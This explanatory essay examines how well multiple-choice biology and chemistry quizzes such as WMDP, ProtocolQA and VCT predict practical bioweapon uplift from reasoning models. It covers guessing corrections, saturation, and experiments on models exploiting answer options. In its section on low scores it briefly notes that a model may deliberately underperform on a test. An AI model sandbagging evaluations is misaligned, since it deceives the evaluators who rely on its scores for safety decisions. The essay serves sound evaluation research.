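# Reasoning models and whether biology and chemistry quizzes still predict practical uplift

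## What the quizzes, troubleshooting tests and trials measure

AI developers and outside specialists run biology and chemistry evaluations on a language model to judge whether it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Many of these evaluations are multiple-choice exams. Since late 2024 the leading systems have been reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working in a long chain of thought before they reply. The training relies largely on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Reasoning models score at or near the top of many of the exams, and researchers now disagree about how well a high score predicts practical help to a real person.

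The people who run these tests have little time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a typical schedule. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for their developers, got access to OpenAI's new model on October 26, 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI released the model on November 17. In such a short period, testers would like to find out whether the model lets novices carry out dangerous laboratory work that they couldn't otherwise do. This is a question about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the internet alone. Measuring uplift directly means recruiting people, dividing them into groups and watching them work. For truly dangerous tasks, nobody can responsibly run that experiment. Testers therefore use a proxy, an easier measurement that stands in for one that is expensive, slow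 or unsafe to make.

The usual proxy has been the knowledge quiz, a test of short multiple-choice questions, mainly about facts. It is easy to repeat. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a page in a UK government library of ready-made tests, describes how to run one such quiz. The tester types a single command, the model answers each question with one letter, and the software calculates the share of correct answers. Another laboratory can later run the same questions on its own model and compare the results. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, reviewed the published safety reports of eight AI companies. Automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They were also the only evaluations whose results were easy to compare across companies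 and over time.

A developer whose model scores low on a quiz can make an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe to release because it cannot give dangerous help. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced one of the most widely used of these quizzes, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They write that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to put the knowledge together into a working sequence of steps. Ho and Berg likewise find a poor score reassuring and a good one "highly ambiguous". A high score therefore removes one argument for safety without establishing that the model is dangerous, and the developer needs better evidence from other sources.

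### From a fact question to a laboratory bench

That better evidence comes in several grades, which cost more the closer they come to measuring uplift. A harmless example shows how they differ. Suppose a student wants to copy a stretch of yeast DNA. The standard method is the polymerase chain reaction, in which a machine repeatedly heats and cools a tube while an enzyme copies the DNA between two short starter pieces, called primers.

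A fact question about this might be "Which ingredient determines where the copied stretch begins and ends?" The options are the primers, the enzyme, the salt solution and the dye. A model trained on a textbook will pick the primers.

A troubleshooting question starts from a failure. The student has run the reaction and checked the product on a gel, a slab that sorts DNA by size. She expected one band but sees four. What should she change? A good answer is to raise the temperature at which the primers attach, because at lower temperatures they also stick to places that match them imperfectly. Answering takes some grasp of how the parts of the reaction interact, but the question's writer has already done part of the troubleshooting by noticing what went wrong and describing it in the right terms.

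In an agentic task, the model uses software tools over many steps to make a finished product, which the tester checks. For example, the model might receive the yeast genome as a file, with instructions to design primers for a named gene and write a program for a pipetting robot. The tester can check by computer whether the primers match only the intended site and whether the program runs. SecureBio built a set of similar tasks, including one on robot code. Its *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes the aim as finding out what models can do, as opposed to what they know.

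The tests described so far don't involve a user. In a keyboard trial, novices write a complete plan for copying the yeast gene. Some have the internet and an AI model, others have the internet alone, and graders mark the plans. The difference between the two groups' marks directly measures uplift, but only in planning. A model that would do very well on the troubleshooting question may add little here if the novice doesn't mention the four bands or can't tell a good reply from a bad one.

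Finally, the two groups can be compared in a laboratory trial, which measures how many people in each group end up with the right DNA in the tube. This also tests tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, and especially physical skill learned by doing, such as drawing up a tiny volume of liquid without an air bubble. Ho and Berg point out that neither quizzes nor text-based trials capture physical skill, and they think only physical studies can properly answer sceptics who regard it as the main obstacle. They also suspect that those sceptics somewhat overrate its importance, because expert virologists do not seem to single it out from the other bottlenecks.

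Even a laboratory trial is a proxy, because its organizers choose a safe task and usually supply the room and equipment. The predictive validity of any of these scores is how well it forecasts the outcome it stands in for. A fact question has much predictive validity only if people who can get the fact from a model also tend to succeed at the planning and hands-on work that follow.

### How the test makers write their questions

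The final version of WMDP, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, contains 3,668 four-option questions. Of these, 1,273 concern biology, 408 concern chemistry, and the rest concern computer security. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They started with threat models, which outline how an attacker might proceed, and wrote questions the attacker might run into. Because they could not publish dangerous facts, they tested knowledge that comes before a hazardous fact, is closely related to it, or forms part of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Two more specialists checked whether each biology and chemistry question revealed sensitive information.

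Li and colleagues tested whether questions near a hazard measure knowledge of the hazard itself. They had removed 122 biology questions while filtering out sensitive material, and they used these as a private test. Two openly available models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. This is decent evidence that the public quiz can stand in for a more dangerous one. But the comparison covers only two models and two multiple-choice tests, and it doesn't involve anyone trying to carry out a task.

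WMDP was also designed from the start to measure unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a model after training, and it was released with an unlearning method. Short factual questions suit this purpose well because the researcher only needs to know whether the model can still supply the fact. In one demonstration, the method lowered a model's biology score from about 76% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a broad exam of general knowledge fell by about four points. The unlearning goal also led the question writers to favour knowledge useful mainly to attackers, so that deleting it would do little harm to ordinary biologists' work.

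WMDP is therefore most informative about risk near the bottom of its scale, where a model that scores 28%, for example, probably lacks the facts. A model that scores 85% has them, but this is unsurprising because Li and colleagues drew many of the biology questions from open-access papers that the models had probably seen in training. They acknowledge that a model that has memorised a sentence may score as well as one that understands it. Ho and Berg find that many of the items read like a science quiz, and suggest that this may be because WMDP was designed for unlearning. If a developer has used unlearning to lower a model's score, the low score is weaker evidence than it would be for an untreated model, and Li and colleagues warn of a false sense of safety.

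The quiz can still be useful. Li and colleagues proposed a fairly modest role for it, in which human experts examine a model more fully if it scores above some threshold. They also argue that knowledge is worth testing even if equipment and materials are the main obstacles, because those obstacles may shrink as laboratory automation and outsourcing spread, and some kinds of knowledge help a person get past them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used WMDP's biology section to check whether filtering a model's training data had kept dangerous facts out of the model. They too describe it as a test of factual knowledge, and say that biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as using tools and interpreting images.

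ProtocolQA is one of eight categories in LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark. The benchmark has 2,457 questions and comes from FutureHouse, an organisation that aims to automate scientific research. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) presents the set as a measure of whether models can do the tasks that research requires, and the set does not cover weapons. To make a ProtocolQA item, the writer takes a published laboratory protocol, adds an error, describes the poor result and asks how to fix it. In the yeast example, the writer might lower the temperature of the hottest step of the cycle so far that the two strands of DNA never separate, report an empty gel, and offer several possible fixes.

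Ho and Berg have two doubts about this design. Planted errors may not resemble the errors people really make, and anyone who can download the correct protocol could just follow it. The second doubt seems to me incomplete, because a novice's experiment can still fail even with a perfect protocol.

An experiment can fail because an enzyme has degraded or the researcher has skipped a tube. A model that understands why each step is there could help her, but the errors in ProtocolQA are all in the written protocol, so it measures that kind of help indirectly at best.

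The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to the conversation a stuck researcher has with a colleague. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of just under six years of research experience contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 questions left, 221 include an image and 101 are text only. SecureBio excluded general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

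Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it targets practical know-how relevant to work with animal viruses. SecureBio notes that VCT does not measure hazardousness itself, since researchers use the techniques it covers every day for beneficial work. SecureBio also partly accepts the objection that only someone with training could ask such detailed questions, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the AI models themselves can take a beginner far enough to get stuck. VCT cannot test whether this happens, but a trial with novices can.

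### Choosing an answer and producing one

A test's content (recall or troubleshooting) is easy to confuse with its format (multiple choice or open-ended). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, lists four biology tests. All four involve troubleshooting, but two are multiple choice and two are open-ended.

| | Choosing among options | Producing an answer |
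|---|---|---|
| Recall | WMDP | A fact question without its options |
| Troubleshooting | ProtocolQA; VCT as SecureBio recommends running it | OpenAI's open-ended ProtocolQA |

OpenAI made the open-ended version of ProtocolQA by removing the answer options from 108 of the multiple-choice questions, which it says makes the test "harder and more realistic". It is more realistic because a student with a bad gel doesn't get a short list of causes that is sure to include the right one. FutureHouse had kept to multiple choice because Rodriques, in 2024, did not trust models to grade free answers in most of the categories. He acknowledged that this format lets a model rule out the unlikely options and guess among the rest.

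An open format can be easier than one with fixed options, though. Testers can run VCT with a single correct option, with free answers that a grader marks against a rubric, or as multiple-response, which SecureBio defines as selecting all the correct answers. Ho and Berg note that multiple-response was harder for models than free answers. So a developer who moves to a harder format does not necessarily make the test more lifelike.

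SecureBio has changed how it labels its own test, VCT. It introduced VCT as a contrast to exam-style questions about academic facts, and has called it a "flagship tacit knowledge benchmark". In the December 2026 report on GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio lists VCT and its successor, VCT-v2, under "knowledge" benchmarks, separate from the agentic ones. Both labels are defensible. The questions concern practical work, but the model only reads a finished description of the problem and marks statements about it, without having to carry out its own advice and see what happens.

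### Why raw scores do not compare

The meaning of a percentage score also depends on the test's format. Blind guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question. If each question instead has five statements to judge true or false, and earns credit only when all five judgements are right, guessing earns (1/2)^5, or about 3%. A score of 22% would be worse than guessing on the first test but about seven times the guessing score on the second.

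The standard remedy is a correction for chance. Let *s* be the raw score and *c* the score from guessing. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is then

s = k + (1 − k)c,

and solving for *k* gives

k = (s − c)/(1 − c).

Correcting for guessing lowers a raw score of 85% on a four-option test to (0.85 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.60/0.75, or 80%. With five true-or-false statements, the correction is small, lowering a raw 44% to about 42%.

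The correction is accurate only if a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. A model that never knows the answer but can always rule out two of the four options will score 50%, which the formula converts to knowing a third of the material. Carelessly written questions can also inflate scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option earns 46% on WMDP's biology section.

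The correction also doesn't put the two formats on one scale. A model that judges each statement correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, will get all five right on 44% of the questions (0.85^5). A reader who sees 85% on one test and 44% on another might conclude that the model is far weaker at the second subject, when much of the gap could come from the marking rule.

Models refuse to answer some biology questions, which also complicates scoring. A refusal-corrected score counts only the questions the model answered. If a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 48 of the remaining 80 right, its refusal-corrected score is 60%, compared with 48% if refusals are marked wrong. SecureBio publishes refusal-corrected scores for VCT and cautions that they do not reflect how much help a user can get when the developer's safeguards are on.

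Many reports compare a model's score with an expert baseline, the score of qualified people on the same test under stated conditions. This avoids some of the problems with formats, since the people face the same marking rule as the model, but the conditions vary widely. For VCT, SecureBio gave each virologist questions from that person's declared specialties, and the average score was still only 22.1%. For the open-ended ProtocolQA, OpenAI tested 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. On LAB-Bench, the human participants could use any tools except AI chatbots, while the models had no tools. The hardest LAB-Bench questions are 41 multi-step puzzles about assembling DNA. Rodriques reports that people often did not find these worth their time to answer, so the human score on them may be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists.

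## Theory: three ways a quiz can stop predicting harm

Correcting a quiz score for guessing and refusals makes it a better record of how a model does on the quiz. How well the score predicts anything else is called its predictive validity. Specialists in testing treat this as one part of construct validity, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define in *Measuring what Matters* as the degree to which a score gives evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. They reviewed 445 papers introducing benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare language models. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. For biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written tasks may not predict success at a laboratory procedure from start to finish.

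Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to use benchmarks as forecasts. Researchers would take the models for which someone has already run an uplift trial and fit an equation of the form

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ,

where U is the measured uplift, each B is a benchmark score and each β is a weight. They would then put a new model's scores into the equation. Trials with people take months, so this would save a great deal of work, and testers could keep the trials for spot checks and for models with a worrying forecast. But the forecast is only good if the relation between scores and practical help stays the same as models change, and there are three ways it might not.

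### Saturation, understatement and inflation

We can plot each model as a dot on a graph, with its quiz score on the horizontal axis and its practical ability on the vertical axis. As long as the quiz predicts practical ability, the dots rise from left to right.

When a quiz saturates, models' practical ability can keep growing while their scores stay the same. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated only if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are close together but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model (the paper mentions reasoning models) may spread them out again. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in the study were saturated. The paper adds that saturation isn't always bad, because a full score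 on a valid test means that models have solved the task. A model at the ceiling of a sound biology quiz does know the biology, but the quiz can't measure what later models can do beyond that.

Understatement means that the same quiz score now goes with more practical ability, so the whole line of dots shifts upwards. This can happen in the middle of the scale, where scores don't look saturated. A harder quiz of the same kind would fix saturation but not understatement.

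Reasoning models offer a plausible cause. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 of them factual questions without letting them look anything up, and made them think for longer. For most of the models, accuracy didn't consistently improve. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning and got almost the same score. Zhao and colleagues explain that if a model never learned an arbitrary fact in training, such as a stranger's birthday, thinking can't supply it. Tracing a fault in an experiment is different, because much of the answer follows from the description of what went wrong. So longer thinking might make a model much better at practical problems while barely changing its recall score.

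Their experiment supports only the recall half of that explanation. They also note that turning reasoning on can still help, but the gains level off as the model thinks longer. A reasoning model may therefore beat its predecessor on a fact quiz, but by a smaller margin than on other tests.

In the opposite case, inflation, the quiz score rises but practical ability doesn't, so the dots move to the right. Models may have seen similar questions in training, or developers may have tuned the models to the test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists both problems. Experiments on the quizzes have shown that clues in the answer options can also inflate scores.

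Inflation causes false alarms, because a model can cross a warning threshold without having become more useful to anyone. It doesn't weaken the inability argument, since a model that scores low despite inflation probably does lack the knowledge. Understatement does weaken that argument, because a threshold that was safe for older models now lets through a more capable one. Saturation leaves the developer with no low score to cite. It also makes it easy to argue, mistakenly, that a new model is safe because it scores no higher than one already on sale. Near the ceiling, the two scores would match even if the new model were far more helpful in practice.

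Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, and they want uplift trials large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. On that view, understatement is the worst of the three failures. But false alarms can keep useful help from ordinary biologists, and people who have seen several may ignore the next one.

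### Eight invented models

This table gives invented scores on a quiz and a practical task for four older models and four newer ones. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation.

| Invented models | Quiz scores | Practical scores, in the same order | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older | 40, 50, 60, 70 | 2, 6, 9, 15 | 0.99 |
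| Four newer | 86, 88, 87, 85 | 20, 35, 55, 40 | 0.18 |
| All eight | | | 0.84 |

About nine-tenths of the covariance behind the pooled figure of 0.84 comes from the gap between the two generations, because newer models do better on both the quiz and the practical task. An evaluator, however, usually has to judge one of the newer models. Two of these score 20 and 55 on the practical task but 86 and 87 on the quiz, so the quiz barely distinguishes them.

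Forecasting from the older models goes wrong as well. The best straight line through them is

practical score = 0.42 × quiz score − 15.1,

which predicts 21 or 22 for every newer model. One of them scores 20, close to the forecast, and the others score 35, 40 and 55. This is saturation and understatement together. If the quiz had 400 questions, the index that Akhtar and colleagues use for bunching at the top, which runs from 0 to 1, would be about 0.02 for the older four and 0.93 for the newer four.

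Part of the fall from 0.99 to 0.18 is a statistical effect called range restriction. A correlation shrinks when everyone in the sample has nearly the same score on one of the measures, even if the underlying relation hasn't changed. Let *r* be the correlation over the full range, and let *u* be the spread of scores in the narrow group divided by the spread in the full one. If the line and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation in the narrow group is

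r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

The newer models' quiz scores have a tenth of the spread of the older models' scores. With *r* = 0.99 and *u* = 0.1, the formula gives 0.57, so the narrower spread alone would have cut the correlation almost in half, even if the quiz still measured the same thing. The rest of the drop comes from the newer models' practical scores, which scatter much more widely around the line.

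So a weak correlation among the latest models isn't proof that a quiz has become invalid. Four models are also far too few to estimate a correlation with any confidence. The evaluator can conclude only that the quiz doesn't help to rank these four.

Real benchmarks behave in similar ways. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, collected scores for 34 models, mostly from their developers' reports, and found a correlation of 0.72 between a coding test and a test of graduate-level science. But the top five coding scores lay within 1.3 points of each other, while the same models' science scores spanned 9.1 points. Although Amin works at a small private lab and the sample is modest, the bunching is visible in the published scores.

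In a larger data set, the correlation between two tests changed sign depending on which models were included. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, compared a test of competition mathematics with a test of multi-step reasoning. The correlation was about +0.5 across 4,576 models but −0.64 among 188 selected models. Bigger models tend to do better on both tests, and Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to the different mix of sizes in the two groups. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation among the 188 was still about −0.63 after they adjusted for size. They suspect that how the 188 were selected, or differences in how developers trained them, also contributed.

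### When all the scores rise together

Even if the pooled correlation were strong and the scores well spread out, that wouldn't show that the quiz measures hazard. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better, but age is the common cause: older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. For language models, the common cause is general ability, which has risen with nearly every generation and raised most test scores.

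Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for WMDP in *Safetywashing*. They ran 26 chat models on 12 general tests, in areas such as mathematics and common sense, and calculated the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This general capability score captured 71% of the variation in the test scores. Its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.875 for WMDP's biology section and 0.81 for its chemistry section. The computing power used to train a model correlated even more strongly with accuracy, at 0.91 for biology and 0.83 for chemistry.

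Ren and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more likely to hold knowledge that someone could misuse. That seems right, but they would have found the same correlation if the quiz measured little apart from general ability. They also warn of the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two measures differ because they have different names. The models they tested predate reasoning models.

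The pattern has persisted since. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations that all had scores on the same 12 benchmarks in July 2026. One general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the variation in models' positions on that factor (R² = 0.505). Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with software tools, but they didn't form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure, 75%, for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. This adds little independent confirmation, because both analyses use scores from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis.

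Some evidence suggests that reasoning models weakened the pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards. The second component seemed to separate "depth of search" from "breadth of recall". If that held generally, fact quizzes would be measuring recall while models were improving at search. But the later group contains only four models, and the comparable figure in Zhu's much larger and more recent sample is 79%, so the general component still looks dominant.

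A quiz can still be useful. If general ability makes a model helpful in a laboratory, any test that tracks general ability will forecast that help to some extent, and even a history quiz might do so. A hazard quiz is worth adding only if it forecasts practical biology better than a general test does. Zhu ran a similar comparison on the four work-like benchmarks. A plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in a benchmark left out of the calculation, and using three factors raised this to 81%, but the gain reversed under a different family of prediction methods. Specialised information may therefore exist, but there isn't much of it, and none of Zhu's benchmarks concerns dangerous biology.

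A forecast that relies on a common cause also fails easily. Unlearning, for example, lowers a model's WMDP score but leaves its general ability almost intact. The lower score then means less practical help only if the deleted facts mattered for that help.

Vaccaro and colleagues' equation has a related weakness. If all the benchmarks rose together in the past, many different sets of weights fit the old data about equally well but can give very different predictions for a new model whose scores don't follow the old pattern. Zhu suggests comparing models released at about the same time, which removes the shared trend just as comparing children of the same age removes the effect of age. For the hazard quizzes, this comparison suffers from range restriction because models released together have scores that bunch near the ceiling, so someone eventually has to measure the practical outcome.

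### Why a low score counts for more than a high one

Evaluators handle these problems by trusting a low score more than a high one, as Ho and Berg do. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic has applied the same logic to a test of biological design, calling it an early indicator and "necessary but not sufficient". In the yeast example, a model that doesn't know what a primer does won't be much help with a gel that shows four bands, but a model that does know might not help either.

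Some invented probabilities show why a low score leaves less doubt than a high one. If one model in five can give dangerous help, 98% of those models score above some threshold, and 30% of the harmless ones do too, then a model below the threshold has a 0.7% chance of being dangerous. A model above it has a 45% chance.

If the harmless models improve until 95% of them pass the quiz, a model that scores high has about a 21% chance of being dangerous, compared with 20% before the test. Low scores become rare, but one would still be somewhat reassuring. If instead the harmless models stay as they were and the dangerous models' pass rate falls to 80%, a model that scores low has a nearly 7% chance of being dangerous, more than nine times the chance before the pass rate fell.

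The reassurance therefore depends on that 98%. Dangerous models will pass nearly every time only if the quiz tests something that the harmful task requires and that the user can't get elsewhere. A model could lack the facts in the quiz and still be dangerous if an attacker doesn't need them or can easily find them. For example, a model might not remember the right temperature for a particular enzyme, but the student can read it on the supplier's website and then ask the model about her four bands.

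Search tools weaken the second condition further, because the model can look up the missing fact. *ABC-Bench* (2026) points out that modern models rarely work from memory alone and usually have web search and other tools, so a quiz taken without tools measures recall that the deployed system may not need. Long reasoning adds to the problem. It can't supply an arbitrary fact, as Zhao and colleagues found, but it can work out a fact that follows from others and help a model decide what to look up and how to use the result. A model with mediocre recall, a search engine and plenty of time to think might give much better practical help than its quiz score suggests.

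A high score is also less alarming when the facts are easy to find, because a model that repeats facts from the first page of search results adds very little uplift.

Even where the assumption holds, a low score is only reassuring if the test showed the model's full ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that performance depends heavily on how the prompt is worded and on the particular examples, which makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a system can't do something dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues write that a model may also deliberately underperform in a test.

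Testers could deal with part of this by allowing search and long reasoning during the quiz. A low score would then be much stronger evidence of inability. But low scores would be very rare, because any competent model with a search engine should do well on questions whose answers are online.

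## Experiments on the tests themselves: answer options, shortcuts and lookup

The way a tester presents a question can raise or lower a model's score without changing what the model knows. To measure this effect, researchers have taken the same test questions and hidden the answer options, hidden the question itself, or supplied facts that the model lacked. The first two methods show how much a multiple-choice score can overstate ability, and the third shows how a low score can understate it.

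### Thinking before or after the options appear

In an ordinary multiple-choice test, a reasoning model thinks at length with the options in front of it. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tried to find out how much of the score depends on this. They ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover mathematics, economics, programming, common sense and general knowledge, and one consists of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The team left the content of the questions and the correct answers alone, and changed only what the model saw and when:

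- The model gets the question and its options together, reasons, and picks one.
- The model gets the question alone, reasons, and writes its own answer.
- The model gets the question alone and reasons about it, and only then sees the options and picks one.
- The model gets the options without the question.

Another variation replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct". On a four-option test, this option replaced the right answer in a quarter of the questions and a wrong answer in the rest.

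Any model that can guess will do better with options than without, so Raman and colleagues subtract the effect of guessing. Let *A* be the model's accuracy when it writes its own answers, *M* its accuracy when it sees the options first, and *n* the number of options. What they call exploitation is the amount by which *M* exceeds the score expected from unaided ability plus blind guessing:

E = M − [A + (1 − A)/n].

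For example, a model that gets 50% without answer options should get 62.5% on a four-option test by guessing on the rest. If it gets 90%, the options have added another 27.5 points.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 can't have gained that much, because it scored 77% without options and so had at most 23 points to gain. Nearly every model still scored higher with the options after the allowance for guessing.

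One innocent explanation, that the model worked out a slightly wrong answer and picked the nearest option, accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. Strict marking may explain some of the rest. The grading program marked a number wrong if it included unnecessary digits that were incorrect, a mistake the model could not make when choosing from the options.

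Models could also answer some questions from the options alone. Every reasoning model did better at this than every non-reasoning model, although the best, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, scored only 13 points above guessing. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using the question and the options together. In mathematics, for example, a model that can't solve an equation can still put each option into it and check which one works.

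Multiple choice remained a good proxy for free-text answers when models reasoned only before they saw the options. A tester can enforce this with an older model by revealing the options at the end and requiring a single-letter answer, but most reasoning models start reasoning again when they see the options. Raman and colleagues could prevent this only with the Qwen3 models, which let the user switch reasoning off for the last step. Testers therefore can't use the safest form of multiple choice on most of the models that now need testing.

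Questions with the option "No other option is correct" are closer to laboratory work, because the right answer might be missing. Most models scored 2 to 15 points lower on them. When the right answer was missing, a 70-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 correctly rejected the other options 58% of the time and chose a wrong one the other 42%. It wrongly rejected all the options in only 6% of the questions that included the right answer.

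Test writers often try to solve the problem by adding more wrong options and making them more tempting. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge exam MMLU, has ten options per question instead of four. After an adjustment for the number of options, reasoning models still got more out of MMLU-Pro's options alone than other models got out of MMLU's. The version of the study that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, adds that the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading guide to the mistake it made. A developer who reads a model's wrong answers on a troubleshooting test to learn which parts of an experiment it misunderstands could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

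### Is answering without the question a cheap trick?

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2026) argues that a model answering from the options alone often uses a more legitimate strategy than relying on superficial cues, such as one option being longer or more precise than the others. The study tested twelve models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, on 1,000 questions from each of three tests, which cover school science, college subjects and graduate subjects. The models answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without step-by-step reasoning.

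The experiment covered 36 pairings of a model with a test. When the models could see the question, reasoning raised accuracy in 27 of them, and the gain was statistically significant in 25. When the models saw only the options, reasoning helped in 15. GPT-5 got 55.7% of the school-science questions right from the options alone, about twice what guessing would give. GPT-5 Mini, a smaller model, scored only slightly higher from the options alone when made to reason for longer.

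The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how much reasoning helps a model that can't see the question. In their options-only test, Raman and colleagues had all the models write out their reasoning, and compared models that had special reasoning training with models that didn't. The gap could reflect other differences between the two groups, such as general ability. Balepur and colleagues isolated the effect of thinking before answering by comparing each model with and without it, and found that the effect was modest.

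Reasoning made some scores on the graduate test more trustworthy. When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Cohere's Command R answered immediately, they scored nearly as well without the question as with it. When they reasoned first, seeing the question clearly improved their scores.

Balepur and colleagues read 180 chains of thought from models answering the school-science test without seeing the questions. Half of the chains had ended in a right answer. The models recalled facts about the options, eliminated statements they judged false, looked for patterns, and tried to guess the missing question. Some used shallow cues, such as favouring the answer 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but shallow reasoning was more common in chains that ended in wrong answers. When a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if it answered correctly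 and 9% of the time if it answered incorrectly.

This evidence is fairly weak. A chain of thought may not reflect what determined the answer, although the ones here passed some basic checks. For example, more than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning which option the model had chosen. Balepur and colleagues also can't rule out that the models had seen the tests in training, though no reconstructed question matched the original word for word.

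One question has a flaw that a careful writer can fix. It asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the shortcut stopped working and the model chose the bottle.

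Balepur and colleagues' argument defends the models' ability more than it defends the scores, because working out a hidden question from four possible answers takes real knowledge. But a user with a failed experiment has no list of possible answers to give the model, so a multiple-choice score can overstate practical help even if every correct answer reflects skill.

### Removing the shortcuts from a biology quiz

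It is unclear how far these results apply to hazard quizzes, and it would be a mistake to take 30 or 40 points off a WMDP score because of them. Most of the evidence so far comes from general tests, and all but two of the models Raman and colleagues tested were open, meaning anyone can download them. Their main comparison also needed questions whose free answers a simple program could mark, which favours numbers and short phrases, whereas many WMDP options are whole sentences. A model also can't check an arbitrary fact by substituting it into an equation.

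O'Brien and colleagues looked for shortcuts in WMDP's biology section by giving three open models the answer options without the questions. The models scored 55%, 51% and 50%, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. Three models guessing independently would all be right on only about 20 questions (1,273 ÷ 64), so luck explains little of this. The three models had not all memorised the quiz either, because the best scorer's training data reportedly ended in December 2023, about three months before WMDP came out. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust quiz.

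They then tested seven small open models, including one of their own. They also ran a version of the quiz that never shows the options side by side. The software calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and picks the highest-scoring answer. Only 1,076 of the questions work in this form. Guessing would still score 25% in every column.

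| Model | All questions (%) | 405 removed (%) | 868 kept (%) | Options not shown together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72 | 89 | 65 | 46 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 70 | 87 | 61 | 50 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67 | 87 | 58 | 43 |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66 | 88 | 56 | 45 |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 64 | 86 | 54 | 38 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61 | 80 | 52 | 36 |
| O'Brien and colleagues' own model | 53 | 73 | 43 | 36 |

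Removing the shortcut questions lowered every score by 8 to 10 points, but the models stayed in the same order. The full quiz therefore still works for ranking these models by biology knowledge. However, removing the questions can change which models cross a fixed threshold. If a developer had set a warning line at 60%, six of the seven models would have crossed it on the full quiz, but only two on the reduced one.

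The scores in the last column are 16 to 26 points lower than on the full quiz, partly because the models can't compare the options. This method can also penalise a model that knows the answer but would phrase it differently, so the true level of knowledge may lie between the last two columns.

The removed questions may also have been easier, so inflation may not explain the whole loss of 8 to 10 points. Suppose a question about copying yeast DNA offers one true statement about what the enzyme does and three false ones. A model that knows the biology can pick the true statement without reading the question, and a program that looks for shortcuts will remove the question.

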